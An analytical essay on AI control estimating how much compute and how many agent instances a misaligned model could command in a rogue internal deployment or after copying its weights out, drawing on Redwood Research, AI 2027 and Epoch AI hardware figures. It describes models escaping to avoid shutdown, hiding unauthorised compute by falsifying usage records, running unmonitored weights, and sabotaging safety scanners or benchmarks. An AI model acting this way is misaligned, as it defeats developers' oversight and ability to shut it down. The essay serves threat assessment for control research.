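# How much compute a misaligned AI could use inside its developer's datacenter and after copying itself out

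## Two ways a misaligned model could run unsupervised, and how to count its workforce

A misaligned AI model has goals that its developer did not intend. AI companies monitor the models they run, to varying degrees, and can switch them off. Much of the research on losing control of AI concerns how a misaligned model might escape that supervision. It could run on its developer's own hardware without the developer's knowledge or permission, which researchers call a rogue internal deployment. Or it could copy itself to hardware that its developer does not control, which they call self-exfiltration, and keep running there as a rogue external deployment. In either case, the number of computers it could obtain and keep would limit how much work it could do.

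A model that copies itself copies its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Anyone with the file can run the model if they also have accelerators, the chips developers use to train and run large models. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists the usual kinds: GPUs, custom-designed ASICs, and Google's TPUs. Training produces the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines inference, which comes after training, as the process in which an AI generates outputs from an input by applying what it learnt. The main thing an unsupervised model would lack is inference compute, the accelerator time used to run a trained model, because it already has its weights and needs no further training to act.

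The wider term "rogue deployment" comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay by Redwood Research, a group that works on using AI systems safely even if they turn out to be misaligned. It means any deployment of a model without the safety measures, whoever set it up. That includes deployments by an employee who runs the model for private ends or a thief who runs it in his own datacenter. The essay also gives a reason to count workers. Amassing enough power to cause a catastrophe takes a great deal of work, at least for AIs that are not wildly more capable than people, and a supervised model could be caught at many points along the way. Starting an unsupervised deployment takes far fewer steps. If that is right, most of the dangerous work happens after the deployment starts, and compute limits how much of it can be done. The argument is weaker if a handful of actions could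 do the damage directly. Redwood Research knows of no compelling case for that, though it names one candidate, sabotaging the alignment of a successor model.

### Where the weights sit

An AI agent usually runs on several machines, as Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* explains. An inference server holds the weights on accelerators and generates text on request. A scaffold server keeps the state of the task. It sends the instructions and the history so far to the inference server, reads the reply, and works out what action the reply calls for. If the action is to run code, the scaffold server passes the code to an execution server, which runs it and returns the result. The scaffold server adds the result to the history and calls the inference server again. This repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

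Anthropic's commercial agent service has a similar design. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a program that calls the company's model, Claude, and runs separately from the sandbox where Claude's code executes. So when somebody runs a Claude agent on a laptop, the commands execute on the laptop but the weights stay in a datacenter, and the laptop doesn't have what it would need to run Claude without that datacenter.

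A rogue internal deployment already has the things that are hardest to get, because the weights sit on the developer's inference servers, next to a large stock of accelerators and a fast network. An unauthorised agent there needs accelerator time that nobody has assigned to it, but it doesn't have to move any files out of the datacenter. Redwood Research describes a similar case in which human hackers fail to get a model out, so they run it inside the developer's datacenter and access it from outside, with most of the benefit of having stolen it. An internal deployment might also have escalated permissions, which would let the AI change jobs and code in the datacenter that it was never assigned. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* ranks the internal case as the worse threat because it might involve these permissions and may offer much more compute.

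A model that escapes must also copy its weights out of the datacenter and then find hardware to run them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) defines the capability only as an AI system's ability to copy its weights from a company's system to an external location. It reports that Jan Leike, then co-leader of a safety team at OpenAI, considered this among the most important dangerous capabilities to monitor. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which tested self-replication with publicly available models, notes that a frontier system acting on its own would have to exfiltrate or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware than the models in those tests.

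### One file, several replicas, many instances

Writers on this subject use the word "copy" to mean different things. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns of an unauthorised "copy of the model weights", which is a file. A reader's comment on the essay *Counting AGIs* quotes a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky, in which copies are workers. The post says that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies" for about a year each. Redwood Research refers to a fine-tuned copy of a model, meaning an altered version, but also writes that escaped AIs might be unable to run many copies.

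A model replica is one full set of weights loaded on accelerators. An agent instance is one stream of work by a model, with its own task and history, and is the nearest thing to a single worker. One replica can serve many instances at once.

The reason lies in how the chips generate text. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the accelerators must read the weights out of memory. They can apply one reading to many conversations at the same time, so the second conversation adds much less work than the first. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this to a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Reading all 500 gigabytes of weights takes the rack a little under a millisecond, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. In Epoch's theoretical model, if each request contains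 8,000 tokens of input, the rack's total output keeps growing until it serves about 870 users at once. Beyond that, the chips have no spare computing power and additional users only slow everyone down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the turning point falls to about 130 users. At 870 users, it would be fair to say that the rack is running either one copy of Kimi K2.6 or 870.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers makes much the same division for a different purpose. He argues that what a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to that conversation's memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware running it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates: the model, the hardware instance, the virtual instance (which several machines may serve together), and the thread. Congdon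 thinks the question is ultimately unproductive, but it matters for counting labour because a thread does roughly one worker's job.

### The workforce formula

The number of agent instances that a stock of accelerators can run at once is

**N = G × r / v**

where G is the number of accelerators available, r is the number of tokens per second that each accelerator generates across all the instances it serves, and v is the number of tokens per second that each instance uses. G × r is the total output, and dividing it by one instance's share gives the number of instances. Suppose that r is 200 and v is 50; both values are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. Each accelerator then supports 4 instances, and 1,000 accelerators support 4,000.

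The formula holds only if the model has at least its minimum footprint, which is the smallest number of accelerators that can hold one replica. Below that, N is zero. If the footprint were 8 accelerators, again an assumed figure, a model with 7 could run no instances, but with 8 it could run 32. This threshold matters little inside a large datacenter, but it could matter a good deal to an escaped model that is acquiring hardware in small lots, particularly if the pieces are in different places and poorly connected.

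Real footprints depend on the chip as much as on the model. The rack in Epoch AI's calculation has 13.4 terabytes of memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, so the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 fit on three chips. That leaves about 58 gigabytes for the instances' working memory, which by Epoch AI's figures is enough for about a dozen instances with 128,000 tokens of context each. When a model runs on few more chips than its footprint, memory may therefore limit the workforce before r and v do. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes other chips that keep the weights in a small, very fast on-chip memory, only 230 megabytes in the first version, so a model with 70 billion weights spans hundreds of them.

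The value of r varies more than the example suggests. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's GB200 chips and their successors, the GB300s, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, after correcting its theoretical model against 111 real test runs. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025. Dividing Epoch's totals by the number of chips gives r, and dividing r by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch assumed users would accept, gives the number of instances per chip.

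| Input per request (tokens) | Output of all chips (tokens per second) | r, per chip | Instances per chip at v = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 5,900 | about 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 1,800 | about 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 150 | about 4 |

The same chip running the same model can support from 4 to 170 workers, depending on how much context each one needs. Long-running agents are best represented by the lower rows of the table, since their histories grow as they work. But the last row probably underestimates how many of them a chip can support, because Epoch assumed that the chips process each request from scratch. An agent's requests repeat most of the same history, so a server can store the part it has already processed and reuse it.

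Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) comes closer to measuring the ratio r / v directly. The company, which benchmarks AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system, with up to 200 turns each and an average input of about 27,000 tokens. It doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses a target for speed or delay, then searches for the exact number at which the system fails. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speed targets at launch were 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second per agent.

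These tests also show that r and v depend on each other, although the formula treats them as independent. Running more agents on a system raises its total output but slows each agent down, so an operator who wants fast workers gets fewer total tokens from the same chips. The same hardware can therefore run anything from many slow instances to fewer fast ones, and an estimate of N is of little use without the speed it assumes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now plots total throughput against speed per agent for this reason. (Its throughput figure can't be used as r because it includes input tokens, even those served from storage.) Agents also generate nothing while they wait for their tools, which takes a median of about one second per call in the benchmark. The value of v should be an average that includes these pauses, so it is lower than the speed at which text appears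 on a screen.

### From instances to labour

Effective workforce means the number of instances running at once, adjusted for their speed and skill relative to a human worker. The adjustment is needed because an instance may write faster than a person thinks but use several times as many tokens to do the same job, or be unable to do it at all.

The adjustment is the least reliable step in the calculation. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates it in two ways. The first starts from human thinking, at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second starts from software tasks of known length collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a working day.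 An instance that generates 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. That equals the work of 18 people by the first conversion, and of between half a person and five people by the second. Both figures apply only to tasks that the model can do, and Epoch AI stresses that current systems cannot do everything that human workers can.

Cumulative labour also depends on how long a deployment runs. It is the effective workforce added up over the time until somebody shuts the deployment down, or workforce multiplied by duration if the workforce stays constant. In two hypothetical cases, each accelerator runs 4 instances, as before, and each instance counts as one worker. A rogue internal deployment with 10,000 accelerators runs for two days before the developer notices, so its 40,000 instances do 80,000 days of work. A rogue external deployment with 100 accelerators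 runs for a year, so its 400 instances do 146,000 days of work, passing the internal deployment's total after 200 days.

The arithmetic doesn't require an internal deployment to be shorter than an external one. Redwood Research expects the internal one to be easier to shut down reliably, because the developer knows where the datacenter is and can turn it all off if necessary. But someone has to notice the deployment first, and one that stays hidden could be both large and long.

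Redwood Research also describes the possible scale in GPU-hours, which combine hardware with time, and its examples range from an agent that diverts a job with 100 authorised GPU-hours to one that controls most of a datacenter. It thinks even 10 GPUs for one hour might allow thousands of unrestricted actions in sequence, which the model could use to look for a more lasting deployment. At the rates assumed above, 10 GPUs could run 40 instances for that hour and generate 7.2 million tokens in total. Each instance would write only 180,000 tokens, so if it took 2,000 actions in a row, it would have 90 tokens for each, about enough for a short command and very little thought. When each step depends on the one before, the deployment's duration and the speed of its instances matter more than their number, so forty instances running for an hour cannot always do what one could do in forty hours.

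## What published threat models say about compute in each case

In the 2024 essay that introduced the term "rogue deployment", Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research divided such deployments into internal and external ones. He expected whoever ran an external one to fine-tune away the model's safety training, but he thought people underrated the internal kind, partly because it would be so easy to start. A model that does AI development on a machine holding its own weights can write a second program that runs those weights without a monitor, and he guessed that twenty lines of simple Python might be enough. An escaping model has to send a very large file over a connection that the developer can restrict, and he was optimistic that simple measures, such as upload limits, would prevent the escape.

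These claims are about which event is likelier, and they barely involve compute. Shlegeris did call compute a crucial way in which rogue deployments vary, but his internal examples range from a few GPUs for an hour to most of a datacenter, so he gives no typical size for an internal deployment. His level of concern also depended on how AIs do their work. He expected a fairly big problem if they do a lot of research with direct access to the weights. If they can do the same research through an interface that only returns text, the twenty-line program has no weights to load.

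### Greenblatt's comparison

His colleague Ryan Greenblatt made compute central to the comparison in *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, also for Redwood Research. He starts with the worst internal case, in which an AI uses a large share of the company's compute, for example 25%, and nobody catches it. The AI also has escalated permissions that extend to every experiment and training run in the datacenter. Greenblatt considers this nearly as bad as a problem can get, and thinks such an AI would have de facto control over the company's core operations. It could use the compute to develop new bioweapons, research cyberattacks, plan how to gain power, or do its own AI research. It could use the permissions to sabotage alignment research and alter alignment techniques as the company applies them.

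He thinks an escaped model would probably have much less compute by default. Other actors would have similarly good models and more hardware to run them on, so they would pull ahead of it in AI capabilities and in other fields. The escaped model would also have no privileged access inside the company. He concludes that a full-severity internal deployment looks substantially more threatening than self-exfiltration.

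Greenblatt's comparison is uneven because he sets the most severe version of the internal case against what an escaped model would have by default. He acknowledges that an internal deployment could be much smaller, or could fail to get full permissions, but he doesn't compare those milder versions with an escape. If his premises hold, the worst case is worse inside the datacenter than outside it. Ranking the two threats by expected harm would also require an estimate of how often an internal deployment comes close to the worst case, which he doesn't give.

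### Compute without access, and access without compute

In the heading for this part of his argument, Greenblatt says that self-exfiltration is the lower priority because it gives the AI less compute. In the text below, he adds that the AI loses privileged access, which is a separate reason and supports a different conclusion.

Suppose an internal deployment has many accelerators but can't access or alter anyone else's jobs. An escaped model could attempt everything that deployment could do with its accelerators, from planning cyberattacks to AI research, but it would have fewer instances and would take longer, perhaps so long that it never mattered. Compute alone therefore gives the internal deployment an advantage of degree, and an escaped model that survives long enough could make up some of the difference.

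*Prioritizing threats* doesn't discuss an AI that has the permissions but hardly any compute. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), about Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't yet scheme against it, has examples of how little work sabotage might take. Google DeepMind uses its Gemini models to write and review code, some of which may belong to safety systems. A misaligned model could add a text-matching rule that makes a code scanner skip certain files, or loosen a threshold in the scoring of a safety benchmark. One instance could make either change in a few lines. An escaped model would have to break back in to do the same, however much hardware it had.

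In those examples, though, the model makes the change during its routine work, so it doesn't need a rogue deployment. A rogue deployment would give it unmonitored time to work out which changes a reviewer would miss. Greenblatt makes a related point, that an AI able to tamper with other jobs could use its compute to get better at tampering.

So his argument depends more on access than his heading suggests. If the main danger is that a misaligned AI corrupts its successor, a small internal deployment could be worse than a large external one. The size of the workforce matters most if the danger is instead that the AI outproduces everyone else.

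### Copy counts in *AI 2027*

Greenblatt doesn't convert his 25% into a number of workers, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has numbers that allow a rough conversion. The scenario describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research with a series of models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. Its copy counts follow from assumptions about chips and models, so they aren't evidence that a real company will have such a workforce. The last row of the table comes from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025), one of the scenario's authors.

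| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies running | Speed relative to human thinking | Share of company compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 6% |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | not given | 6% |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50 times | not given |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | not given | not given |
| End of 2027 (Dean) | superintelligent AI | about 1 million | 50 times | 6% |

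A copy in this table is closer to an agent instance than to a model replica, but it isn't quite one worker. The March workforce equals 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, or 1.5 million such coders at ordinary speed. That implies four copies for each sped-up coder. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the figure at roughly eight, which would halve the total to 750,000. A factor of two matters little in a scenario this speculative, but it shows that a count of copies gives only a rough count of workers.

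If 6% of the company's compute runs 250,000 copies, 25% would run a little over a million. This is probably an overestimate, because Dean expects the company to run its AI researchers mostly on chips specialised for inference, and an AI that took a quarter of all the compute would have to use many chips meant for other work.

Dean's figures also allow a comparison with an escaped model. He measures compute in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used in 2024, and expects each of the two or three largest developers to have the equivalent of 15 to 20 million of them by the end of 2027. Six per cent of that is about a million, so in his forecast each H100-equivalent runs about one copy at 50 times human speed. An escaped model with 1,000 H100-equivalents would run about 1,000 copies, or fewer if it couldn't get the specialised chips. An internal deployment with 25% of the developer's stock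 would run about four million. Both would use the same weights, so the number of copies each could run is roughly proportional to its stock of accelerators. Dean warns that this part of his forecast depends far more on the scenario's rapid progress than his estimates of chip production do.

In AI 2027, progress doesn't increase in proportion to the number of copies. In March, the equivalent of 1.5 million coders speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by only a factor of 4, because coding soon stops being the main limit on research. By June, OpenBrain uses about four times as much compute on experiments as on the AIs that run them. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking 50 times faster, raise the speed-up to about 50. AI 2027 attributes this limit to a shortage of compute for experiments. If real AI research works like this, an escaped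 model would be worse off than its copy count suggests, because it would have to split a small stock of accelerators between running its researchers and running their experiments. Hacking or fraud would need far less compute for experiments, so the copy count would be a better guide to what the model could do in those areas.

AI 2027 includes one case of a rival running stolen weights on less hardware. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and, by August, has about 10% of the world's AI compute, against OpenBrain's 20%. Its researchers progress at half OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to the lack of compute. OpenBrain also has a better model by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute. But it follows the same reasoning as Greenblatt's claim that better-equipped rivals would outpace an escaped model, and China has far more hardware than he expects such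 a model to have.

OpenBrain assigned compute to all the copies in the table and monitors them with older models, so none of them is a rogue deployment. Agent-4 is misaligned and schemes against the company, but it doesn't divert accelerators or try to escape, because the company already trusts it to design its successor. It has 300,000 copies because it does the work OpenBrain assigns. Most of their labour has to go on work that looks acceptable to OpenBrain, so only part of it serves Agent-4's own ends. A rogue deployment would be worthwhile only if the extra freedom made up for the risk of getting caught.

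Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI in that position would probably stay in the datacenter, since somebody would eventually notice an escape, but they give reasons they might be wrong. The AI might find it hard to pass its goals on to its successor. Getting caught might not set it back much if a company racing its competitors responds with hasty fixes. And copies outside the datacenter could act quickly and aggressively, because they wouldn't need human approval.

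Other scenario writers have let the AI escape. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, departs from *AI 2027* in mid-2026 and describes a more chaotic future. *What if agent 4 breaks out* compares several scenarios in which AIs replicate freely over the cloud, and outlines a timeline where Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 after discovering plans to replace it with a safer version and shut it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also starts from the possibility that Agent-4 resists. These scenarios differ from *AI 2027* in their assumptions and add no data on compute, but the planned shutdown changes the AI's choice, because an AI that expects to lose its datacenter compute is choosing between a small amount of outside hardware and none.

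### Whether a quarter of the compute could go missing

Somebody at the company ought to notice if a quarter of its accelerators were doing unauthorised work. That is as much as OpenBrain allocates to all its experiments in its compute budget for June 2027. Compute also limits the company's progress by then, so the loss would show up as longer queues or fewer results.

Greenblatt takes this objection seriously but replies that such large use becomes most plausible once AIs already do most AI research by themselves, because people at the company may then understand much less of what is going on. Deceiving them would require about as much skill at working alone as automating large parts of AI research, so the ability to hide the deployment and the conditions for hiding it might arrive at around the same time. He adds that AIs may be fast and well coordinated enough to outpace the people who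 check that everything is consistent. *AI 2027* depicts such a company, where human researchers spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs produce.

This reply is a reason to think the worst case is possible, but not that it is likely. Greenblatt calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear" and would like security experts to study it. He is more confident that they would be viable for wildly superhuman AIs, as long as the defences aren't superhuman too.

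The reply also has a gap, because someone who doesn't understand the research can still add up the accelerator hours and compare the total with the jobs the company approved. To hide a quarter of the compute, an AI would have to falsify those records or make its own work look like approved jobs, and either would probably require escalated permissions. Compute and access are separate advantages in a small deployment, but in a very large one the AI could hardly keep the compute without the access.

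However, the claim that an internal deployment has more compute doesn't depend on the 25% figure. On Dean's forecast, a thousandth of a leading developer's compute at the end of 2027 would be 15,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough by Dean's ratio to run the same number of copies. If the company spent a quarter of its compute on experiments, a deployment of that size would use 0.4% of the compute for experiments and might be mistaken for one more experiment. It could be larger than anything an escaped model manages to rent or steal, depending on prices and on how much money the escaped model can raise. But that much compute wouldn't give the internal deployment control of the company's core operations, so it would be a much milder threat than the one Greenblatt ranks first.

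The argument applies only once AIs do most of the AI research. Before then, people still know what most of the computing jobs are for, so a hidden deployment would probably have to be small or brief. It might resemble the smallest example in Shlegeris's essay, a few accelerators for an hour. An escaped model that kept a modest number of rented chips for months could do more work than that.

### How an escaped model could make up the difference

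Greenblatt gives no figure for how much compute an escaped model would have. METR has studied "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and multiply without human control. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying at scale, potentially to millions of human-equivalents. If that is right, an external workforce could be about as large as the 1.5 million coder-equivalents that OpenBrain has in March 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. The two figures use different units and assume different models, and METR's is a potential total, not a forecast. Still, an escaped model with "much less compute" than a leading developer could have a great deal. *AI 2027* is more doubtful about the long run. In its scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but nobody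 knows how well it would do over the following weeks.

Better-equipped rivals matter most if the escaped model needs to beat them, for example at building the next generation of AI, and less if it only needs enough compute to do serious damage. Greenblatt accepts that a sufficiently capable escaped model could be lethal if attack is much easier than defence, if people spend too little on defence, or if AIs have structural advantages. A rival with a thousand times as many accelerators offers some protection against a cyberattack if it uses some of them to find and fix weaknesses first.

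The case for treating escape as the smaller threat also depends on the leading companies continuing to develop more capable models, so it is weakest for people who want the option of a long pause. Greenblatt notes that an escape might make it impossible to pause or slow AI development safely. If the companies stopped for a year, the escaped model could spend that year gathering hardware and improving itself while they used only part of their advantage. It might well last that long, since *Lessons from External Review* describes a model on outside infrastructure as "significantly harder to shut down".

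An escaped model might also find a government willing to host it. Greenblatt considers a government that has more compute and resources than the AI but can't steal the model itself. The government would get a model it couldn't otherwise have, and the AI would get hardware and protection. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, defence officials fear what a rogue AI could do with an adversary of the United States, though they aren't especially concerned about what it could do alone. The scenario's notes compare the AI to Cortés, who left Tenochtitlán and came back with the armies of its rivals.

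By the scenario's numbers, an escaped model allied with China could have more compute than an internal deployment. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, so an internal deployment with a quarter of it would have 5%, while China has 10%. But the Chinese government would want most of the work done for its own purposes, and it might monitor the model at least as closely as the developer did. The AI would need half of China's compute for its own ends to match the internal deployment. A smaller share could still be far more than it could get alone, and the state would have a reason to keep it running for years. The possibility of an alliance is therefore a strong objection to the premise that an escaped model must be short of compute, although it assumes a government reckless or desperate enough to accept the offer.

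The offer loses its value if the government already has similar weights. Greenblatt thinks one more escape adds little if the model is already public or many actors have stolen it, though he would still prefer the weights to be in human hands. He reasons that rogue AIs would compete for the same vulnerable machines, fraud victims and rentable chips, so a newcomer couldn't afford to run many copies if earlier ones had already taken the best opportunities. The combined workforce of rogue AIs outside could still be large, but preventing one more escape would do little to reduce it. A rogue internal deployment would still be valuable to the AI, because public weights don't come with the developer's accelerators or permission to change the developer's code.

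How much this matters depends on how similar the other weights are. In *AI 2027*, the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* puts the leading companies' AIs a year or two ahead when discussing whether open-source AI matters to the scenario. An escaped model with a lead like that could find vulnerabilities that the public models had missed and earn more per rented chip, so it could outbid them for hardware even in a crowded market.

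## Estimates from developers' hardware: the workforce inside the datacenter

Greenblatt's 25% is a hypothetical share, and Dean's figures for the end of 2027 are a forecast. Researchers can now compare both with estimates of developers' existing hardware, based on satellite images, company filings and power figures.

As of November 2026, the AI datacenter with the highest power capacity is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs its own chips for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), compared with 946 for Colossus 2 in Memphis and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these datacenter estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

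Power is only a rough guide to how many agents a site could run, because chips differ. New Carlisle had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates as equal to 470,000 H100s. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a filing by the site's owner, SpaceX, that lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. That makes about 440,000 chips, fewer than at New Carlisle but equal to 1.1 million H100s. This count fits the estimate of the site's power. Servers with these chips draw about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, or 840 megawatts in total, and the site's other computing equipment could account for most of the remaining power.

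The chips a developer uses don't correspond to any one site. SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, while OpenAI rents from several cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each of five developers' chip use across all sites at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
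|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. It comes from power totals that the company disclosed, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. All these totals go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. Dean expects a leading developer to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027,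 which would require somewhat slower growth.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes training. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. Epoch AI's earlier work found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A hidden deployment might therefore run among thousands of modest jobs, where it would be harder to spot than beside a single enormous one.

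### Agents that companies already run

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and analysed more than a billion decisions that month. If all the decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. A model can write a short command in a second or two, so the agents probably spend much of their time on longer reasoning or waiting for tools and people.

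These agents need little hardware if Anthropic's models take about as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's serving estimates. At 4 instances per chip, the rate for very long inputs, 30,000 agents would occupy 7,500 GB200-class chips, or 1.7% of Colossus 2. At 50 per chip, the rate for 25,000-token inputs, they would occupy 600 chips, or about 0.14%. Anthropic's models may need much more compute, and the company doesn't publish their size. Still, an unauthorised deployment using 1% of a large site could plausibly be as big as the authorised workforce on Anthropic's main platform.

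OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per working day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. At that ratio, Anthropic would need 30,000 researchers to keep its agents busy, which is three times Epoch AI's rough count of all employees at the leading developers in late 2025. Either Anthropic uses agents far more heavily or the two companies define an agent differently. For instance, one might count the subagents that an agent starts, or agents that are open but idle.

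Both figures come from a period of very fast growth. Total agent runtime in OpenAI's research organisation was still below total human labour before June. OpenAI's chart of daily spending by the median researcher, as software developer Simon Willison describes it on his blog, stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 in June and climbs to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October analysis in which this spending has recently doubled about every month. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's compute devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. As authorised use grows, an unauthorised deployment of a fixed size becomes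 a smaller part of the total and easier to mistake for ordinary work.

### Three sizes of internal deployment

A simple starting point is a site with 500,000 accelerators that each run 4 instances. With 8 accelerators, about as many as one employee might have, an AI could run 32 instances. With 1% of the site's accelerators it could run 20,000, and with 25% it could run 500,000.

Using Colossus 2's count of about 440,000 chips lowers the two larger results by 12%. The number of instances per chip affects the results far more. The assumed 4 instances per chip matches Epoch AI's rate for very long inputs, but the rate rises to about 50 for shorter ones. The last column of the table converts chips to human workers rather than AI instances. It uses Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers" on the 480,000 H100-equivalents it then used for inference.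 That is about 15 workers per H100, or 37 per GB200-class chip.

| Share of the site | 500,000 chips, 4 instances each (assumed) | 440,000 chips, 4 instances each | 440,000 chips, 50 instances each | 440,000 chips, human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | 32 | 32 | 400 | about 300 |
| 1% | 20,000 | about 18,000 | 220,000 | about 160,000 |
| 25% | 500,000 | 440,000 | 5.5 million | about 4 million |

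The figures in the worker column are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 7 million figure runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, so 25% of the site could equal anywhere from 230,000 to 170 million workers. In *Compute as People*, the blogger Casey Milkweed makes a cruder calculation from API prices and the cost of running an H100, and estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. That is 2 workers per H100, or about 560,000 on a quarter of Colossus 2, which is near the bottom of that range. Both estimates cover only the tasks that models can already do.

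The 8-chip row also assumes that the model fits on eight chips. Eight GB200-class chips have about 1,490 gigabytes of memory, which a model of almost 3 trillion weights would fill at half a byte per weight, leaving none for the instances. Epoch AI's rates also come from full racks of 72 chips, and a group of 8 would produce somewhat less per chip. An agent could avoid both problems by sending its requests to an inference server that already has the model loaded, but its text would then pass through the company's systems, where a monitor might read it.

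Eight chips is at least a realistic number for one person to use. OpenAI reports that researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 of tokens a day at API prices. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, $7,000 buys 700 million tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 implies about 40 million tokens a day per H100-equivalent, so 700 million would take about 18 H100-equivalents, or 7 GB200-class chips. This conversion is rough, because newer models have different prices and the bill also includes input tokens. The median researcher, at $600 a day, would use less than one GB200-class chip.

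Researchers' experiments also use far more hardware than their coding agents do. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research and development, as at OpenAI, and the companies had about 10,000 employees in total, the average was roughly 300 H100-equivalents per employee, or 120 GB200-class chips. Much of this compute goes to large shared projects that no single employee controls. But an agent that could start jobs with only an ordinary researcher's access might reach dozens of chips. It would then have hundreds or thousands of instances, compared with 32 to 400 in the 8-chip case.

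### Karnofsky's estimate from training compute

In 2022, before most of these datacenters existed, Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimated that a developer could run several hundred million copies of a human-level AI for a year on its own hardware, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumed that training the first such system, around 2036, would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for one year.

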